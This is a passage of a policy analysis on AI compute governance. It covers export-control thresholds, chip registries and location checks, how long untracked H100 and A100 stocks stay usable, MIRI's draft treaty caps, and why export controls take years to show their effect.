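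The case for raising limits is that ordinary products eventually exceed a fixed limit. The TPP of Nvidia's best chip rose elevenfold between the A100 and the B300, or about 62% a year. By commonly quoted figures, the RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, has a TPP of about 5,300, more than an A100. Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, said the controls "should evolve with changes in technology", according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Sastry and colleagues also recommend reviewing the list of controlled technologies periodically. The January limits seem to be based on existing products. The rule in the Federal Register (2026) gives the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples, and the MI325X's TPP of about 20,900 is just under the limit of 21,000.

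The case against raising limits is strongest when the aim is to keep a particular dangerous capability out of reach. If every year the limit rises 62% and algorithms become three times as efficient, the best permitted chip can do almost five times as much toward that capability each year. A rising limit makes more sense when the aim is to keep a constant lead, since the ratio between the best chip and the best permitted chip doesn't change.

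The relaxed policy applies to exports from the United States, and most other license applications still face a presumption of denial, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). A used H100 in Malaysia therefore appears harder to sell legally to China than an identical one in the United States.

### Registries for chips already sold

A chip registry records who owns each chip and where it is. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that governments should treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium and know reliably where they are. New chips are fairly easy to register, because inspectors can record them at a small number of factories. But Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that millions of AI chips were already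 in use and that, as far as they knew, nobody had tracked them centrally.

For those chips, Scher and Thiergart propose starting with simple methods. Owners would declare their chips, inspectors would check a random sample, and cameras would make sure none left the building. This could begin immediately if governments agreed to let foreign inspectors in. Governments could also offer tax incentives to universities and small companies that move their chips into large data centers, where inspections are easier.

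Some chips could also prove their location. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is near the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide system would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. The H100 has a secure area that could hold the key, but the A100 came out before Nvidia added this feature to its data center GPUs. Even on an H100, anyone who extracts the key can fake the location, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand a determined government.

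| Measure | Works on chips already sold? | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Registry and inspections | Yes | Little, once governments agree |
| Location software | Only on chips with a secure key | Near term |
| Secure processor in a tamper-proof case | Yes, with physical access | 1–3 years |
| Security built into new chips | No | 2–5 years (Scher and Thiergart) or 5.5–8 years (Ansari) |

The estimates in the last row include the time needed for secure chips to become common. If the world total keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, chips sold before the change will make up 2.6% of it four years later.

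Even 2.6% can be a large number of chips. If the total is 50 million H100e when secure chips go on sale, and 1.5% of the older chips fail each year, about 47 million H100e without the new features still work four years later. Delay increases that number. If developing the secure chips takes 18 months and sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the world will have about 200 million H100e of insecure chips when the first secure one goes on sale.

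Another measure that works on old chips is to slow the cables that connect them. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of, say, 128 chips with fast links inside the group and a very slow link to the outside. Text needs little bandwidth, so if each chip generates 2,000 tokens a second, the whole group sends out only about 1 MB per second. Training across groups requires exchanging corrections to the model's parameters. For a 30-billion-parameter model at 16 bits, these take up 60 GB, so one exchange at 1 MB per second would take almost 17 hours. New training methods make this measure less secure because they exchange data less often. Ansari mentions a project, INTELLECT-1, whose computers exchanged data only once every 38 minutes.

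Older undeclared chips are easier for inspectors to find in one respect, because they use more electricity for the same speed. At the wattages given earlier, 10,000 H100e of A100s draw about 29 MW, compared with 8 MW for GB200s. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate of about 500 data centers worldwide with more than 10 MW of capacity, so inspectors looking for a 29 MW site would have relatively few to check. The owner could still divide the A100s among several smaller sites.

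### How long an untracked stock would last

Suppose that 450,000 new H100s are outside any registry, about as much computing power as ChinaTalk thinks smugglers brought into China in 2024 and 2025. If nobody adds any more, the number still working depends on the survival curve:

| Years later | Average life of 5 years | Average life of 9 years | 1.5% fail each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 440,000 | 450,000 | 437,000 |
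| 5 | 225,000 | 448,000 | 417,000 |
| 8 | 10,000 | 336,000 | 399,000 |
| 10 | 200 | 114,000 | 387,000 |
| 12 | 1 | 10,000 | 375,000 |

The first two columns again use a standard deviation of 1.5 years. The last column is probably too high after year five because chips may start to wear out.

Ten thousand H100s running at 50% of their 8-bit peak can perform 10^26 operations in 117 days. The untracked stock would therefore remain large enough for a training run of that size for about eight years with the shortest lifespan and twelve with the middle one. Retirement is unlikely to shorten these times much if the owner can't buy replacements.

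Better algorithms could make the stock more dangerous even as it shrinks. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year and the owners learn the new methods, the stock's ability to train a model of a given quality peaks after almost seven years, even with the shortest chip lifespan. Only an eighth of the chips would still work by then, but together they would have about 200 times the original stock's ability to train such a model. If algorithms become 1.9 times as efficient each year, as in Patel and Han's small training runs, this ability peaks after about five and a half years at roughly 13 times its original level.

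### How a treaty might count chips

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt work on superhuman AI, published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty would require any group of chips larger than 16 H100e to be in a declared facility open to inspection. It defines an H100-equivalent by 16-bit speed or TPP instead of 8-bit speed. It would also require monitoring for any group of chips with more than 1,280 GB of memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s.

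American rules have used much higher limits. Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required reports on clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, according to Ansari. The November 2026 rule on renting chips to Chinese companies sets its limit at 12 million TPP. The table shows roughly how many chips of each type fit under each limit:

| Limit | H100s | A100s | H20s |
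|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 operations per second (at 16 bits) | 101,000 | 321,000 | 676,000 |
| 12 million TPP | 760 | 2,400 | 5,100 |
| MIRI draft, speed only | 16 | 50 | 106 |
| MIRI draft, memory only | 16 | 16 | 13 |

A single cluster of all of China's roughly 198,000 A100s would have been below the first limit at 16-bit speed but above it at 8-bit speed. The second limit allows 5,100 H20s, which have as much memory bandwidth as about 6,000 H100s.

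The memory limit in MIRI's draft removes the extra allowance that older and downgraded chips would get under a speed limit alone. Scher and colleagues included it to prevent secret training runs spread over many small groups of chips, but it also restricts H20s much more tightly than a speed limit would. However, it burdens owners with very little computing power. A university with 17 A100s would have to put them in a monitored facility, although they amount to only 5.4 H100e. The 128 second-hand V100s that Cao and colleagues assembled would also need monitoring, since their combined TPP of 256,000 is slightly above the draft's limit of 253,184.

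Small clusters would come under control last. Scher and colleagues would register clusters above 10,000 H100e on the first day, above 1,000 within ten days, and above 100 within a hundred days. They allow two years for the rest, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be quite hard to find.

Other proposals limit the computation that goes into an AI system. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, a draft that Andrea Miotti co-wrote, would ban developing systems with more than a set amount of computation. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, adds a limit on how fast a system can run inference. The age of the chips doesn't affect such a cap, because 10^24 operations are the same on an A100 as on a B300. But to enforce it, inspectors would have to know what the chips were doing, which is harder than counting them.

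MIRI's draft combines the two approaches. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the draft requires monitoring for training runs above 10^22 operations and bans those above 10^24. The limit for further training of a finished model is 10^23 operations. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. Sixteen A100s, running at half their 16-bit peak, would take 46 days and almost 13 years.

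### Whether the cap should shrink

A cap of 16 H100e allows more capable models each year if algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues assume threefold progress a year, from an older estimate than the sixfold one discussed earlier, and conclude that the size of cluster needing monitoring would have to shrink threefold a year as well. MIRI puts an H100 at three to ten times the computing capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so a shrinking cap would eventually cover home computers:

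| Yearly gain from algorithms | Cap falls to one H100 | Cap falls to consumer PCs |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold | 4.3 years | 6–8 years |
| 3-fold | 2.5 years | 3.5–4.6 years |
| 6-fold | 1.5 years | 2.2–2.8 years |

The first row may be the most relevant, because Patel and Han measured it on small training runs, and a group of 16 chips can't do large ones. Even so, a shrinking cap becomes impractical within a decade. Aguirre warns that the hardware needed for powerful AI could become "uncomfortably small." Scher and colleagues would avoid this by restricting research into better algorithms. Their draft treaty also lets its technical director change the limits immediately in an emergency, for up to 30 days.

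There is also a good argument for leaving the cap unchanged at first. Sixteen H100s would need about 200 years to perform 10^26 operations. If the compute needed to reach a given capability fell threefold each year, it would still take almost five years before those chips could train an equally capable model in one year. Each reduction in the cap would also bring in more small groups that inspectors can hardly find, and Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale computing from compute governance.

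If the treaty is meant to keep a fixed capability out of reach, the cap should eventually shrink, but in response to progress measured on small training runs, because the yearly rate of progress is too uncertain for a fixed schedule. If the treaty is meant only to stop anyone from overtaking the leading countries, and those countries keep adding compute, the cap need not shrink.

### Broken and unwanted chips

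MIRI's draft treats broken, surplus and retired chips as working until inspectors certify their destruction, and it bans salvaging parts without permission. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments buy broken chips at a reduced price so that no one repairs them. These measures are sensible because workshops in Shenzhen already repair broken chips.

The rule also makes it harder to hide working chips by reporting them as failures. If 25,000 of a country's million H100s failed over five years, it could report 141,000 failures and still be within the plausible range of 0.5% to 3% a year. If it has to hand over every chip it reports as dead, it can't hide the other 116,000 this way.

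The draft allows limits on chip production that leave room for replacing aging chips. If 1.5% of chips fail each year, a stock of 50 million H100e needs 750,000 H100e replaced annually. If chips last only five years on average, about 10 million H100e will eventually need replacing each year. A government could exaggerate its failures and use the extra chips to expand its stock, unless it has to surrender an old chip for every replacement.

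*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), by Mauricio Baker, describes how someone could divert chips from a disposal site by falsely reporting that they had been melted. Baker mentions one safeguard, storing chips before destroying them so that they are unusable or obsolete by the end. But storage doesn't slow a chip down. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a chip stored for five years can then do 243 times as much toward a fixed goal. Storage therefore makes diverted chips less useful for catching up with the leaders but possibly more useful for reaching a fixed level of danger, a risk that prompt destruction avoids.

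### Why export controls take time to work

Export controls stop new chips from arriving but leave earlier cohorts in place. Suppose a country's stock has been growing by a factor *g* each year, and controls reduce deliveries to a share *c* of what they would have been. Ignoring failures, the stock after *T* years compared with what it would have been is:

(1 + *c* × (*g*^*T* − 1)) ÷ *g*^*T*

If the controls block 80% of deliveries, *c* is 0.2 and the eventual reduction is 80%. The country approaches it only gradually:

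| Years of controls | Stock compared with the start (2.5-fold growth) | Reduction caused by controls (2.5-fold growth) | Reduction caused by controls (1.5-fold growth) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 times | 48% | 27% |
| 2 | 2.1 times | 67% | 44% |
| 3 | 3.9 times | 75% | 56% |
| 4 | 8.6 times | 78% | 64% |

The stock keeps growing throughout and is eight times its original size after four years. An observer who looked only at that growth might conclude that the controls had failed, even though the country would have had more than four times as much compute without them. Slower growth lengthens the delay because chips that arrived before the controls remain a large part of the total for longer.

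Effects on AI models can take even longer. Suppose deliveries stop completely when a developer has ten times as many chips as it needs for a frontier training run. The developer can keep up for about 20 months if the computation in such runs quadruples every year, or for almost six years if it grows only 1.5-fold a year. Kaplan's statement that most Claude models of 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations suggests that growth may now be slower, which would give holders of old chips more time.

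A fair test of export controls has to match a model to the rules that applied when its chips were sold. DeepSeek trained V3 in 2024 on H800s, which Nvidia could sell to China until October 2023. V3 is good evidence that the 2022 rule left a large gap, but weak evidence about the 2023 rule that closed it.

Supporters of a failing policy can also use the delay as an excuse to ask for more time. Chip deliveries and prices are better early tests because they respond within months. If as many chips are arriving a year after a ban as before it, more time will not make the ban work. By contrast, the tripling of H200 prices in China is early evidence that restrictions by both governments have made the chip scarce.

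Relaxing controls has a faster effect that is harder to reverse. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) argues that access to the H200 meaningfully extends the period over which China can plan. If the reported 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong entered service and 1.5% failed each year, about 556,000 would still work after five years, whatever the United States decided in the meantime. MIRI's draft treaty seems to underestimate this effect. It restricts sales of chips between member countries less than sales of chipmaking equipment, partly because chips typically have a life of "only a few years". The equipment is still the greater long-term risk because it can produce new chips for many years, but a country that bought chips and then left the treaty could probably use them for longer than the draft assumes.

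### Whether old chips are worth tracking

Old chips make up a shrinking share of the world's computing power, but tracking them still takes inspectors, money and political goodwill. China's A100s already account for only about 0.1% of a world total of 50 million H100 equivalents. A government with few inspectors might do better to register new chips at the factory and ignore old ones.

That argument assumes that danger depends on a holder's share of the world's compute. This could be true if only the most advanced models are dangerous, or if defenders with newer chips can counter anything someone does with older ones. The argument also assumes that sales keep growing quickly, since old chips make up a much larger share of the total when it grows slowly.

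Scher and colleagues reply that the risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips. At 35% utilization, 1,980 A100s could perform 10^24 operations, the most MIRI's draft allows, in 54 days. Those chips are 1% of China's A100s and about 0.001% of the world's computing power. This reply assumes that some fixed amount of computation is enough to do serious harm, and that the owner has the necessary methods and can use the chips together without anyone noticing. The chips need not be in one place. Scher and Thiergart consider a run on 100,000 H100s spread over 20 data centers and think a government would willingly accept an extra cost of 30% to hide the run.

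Even a complete registry would be useless against some dangers, though. In about 11 days, a single A100 could perform all the operations used to train AlphaFold. If a similarly small model could help someone design a weapon, governments would have to control something other than chips, such as the materials needed to build the weapon. Sastry and colleagues accept that compute governance can't deal with such models.

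Tracking old chips is therefore most valuable against dangers that require hundreds or thousands of them. A cluster of 3,200 A100s, about 1,000 H100e, draws roughly 3 MW and is worth inspecting. The case for finding every group of 17 chips is much weaker. Scher and colleagues consider models trained with 10^22 operations harmless so far, and training one takes 16 A100s a month and a half.
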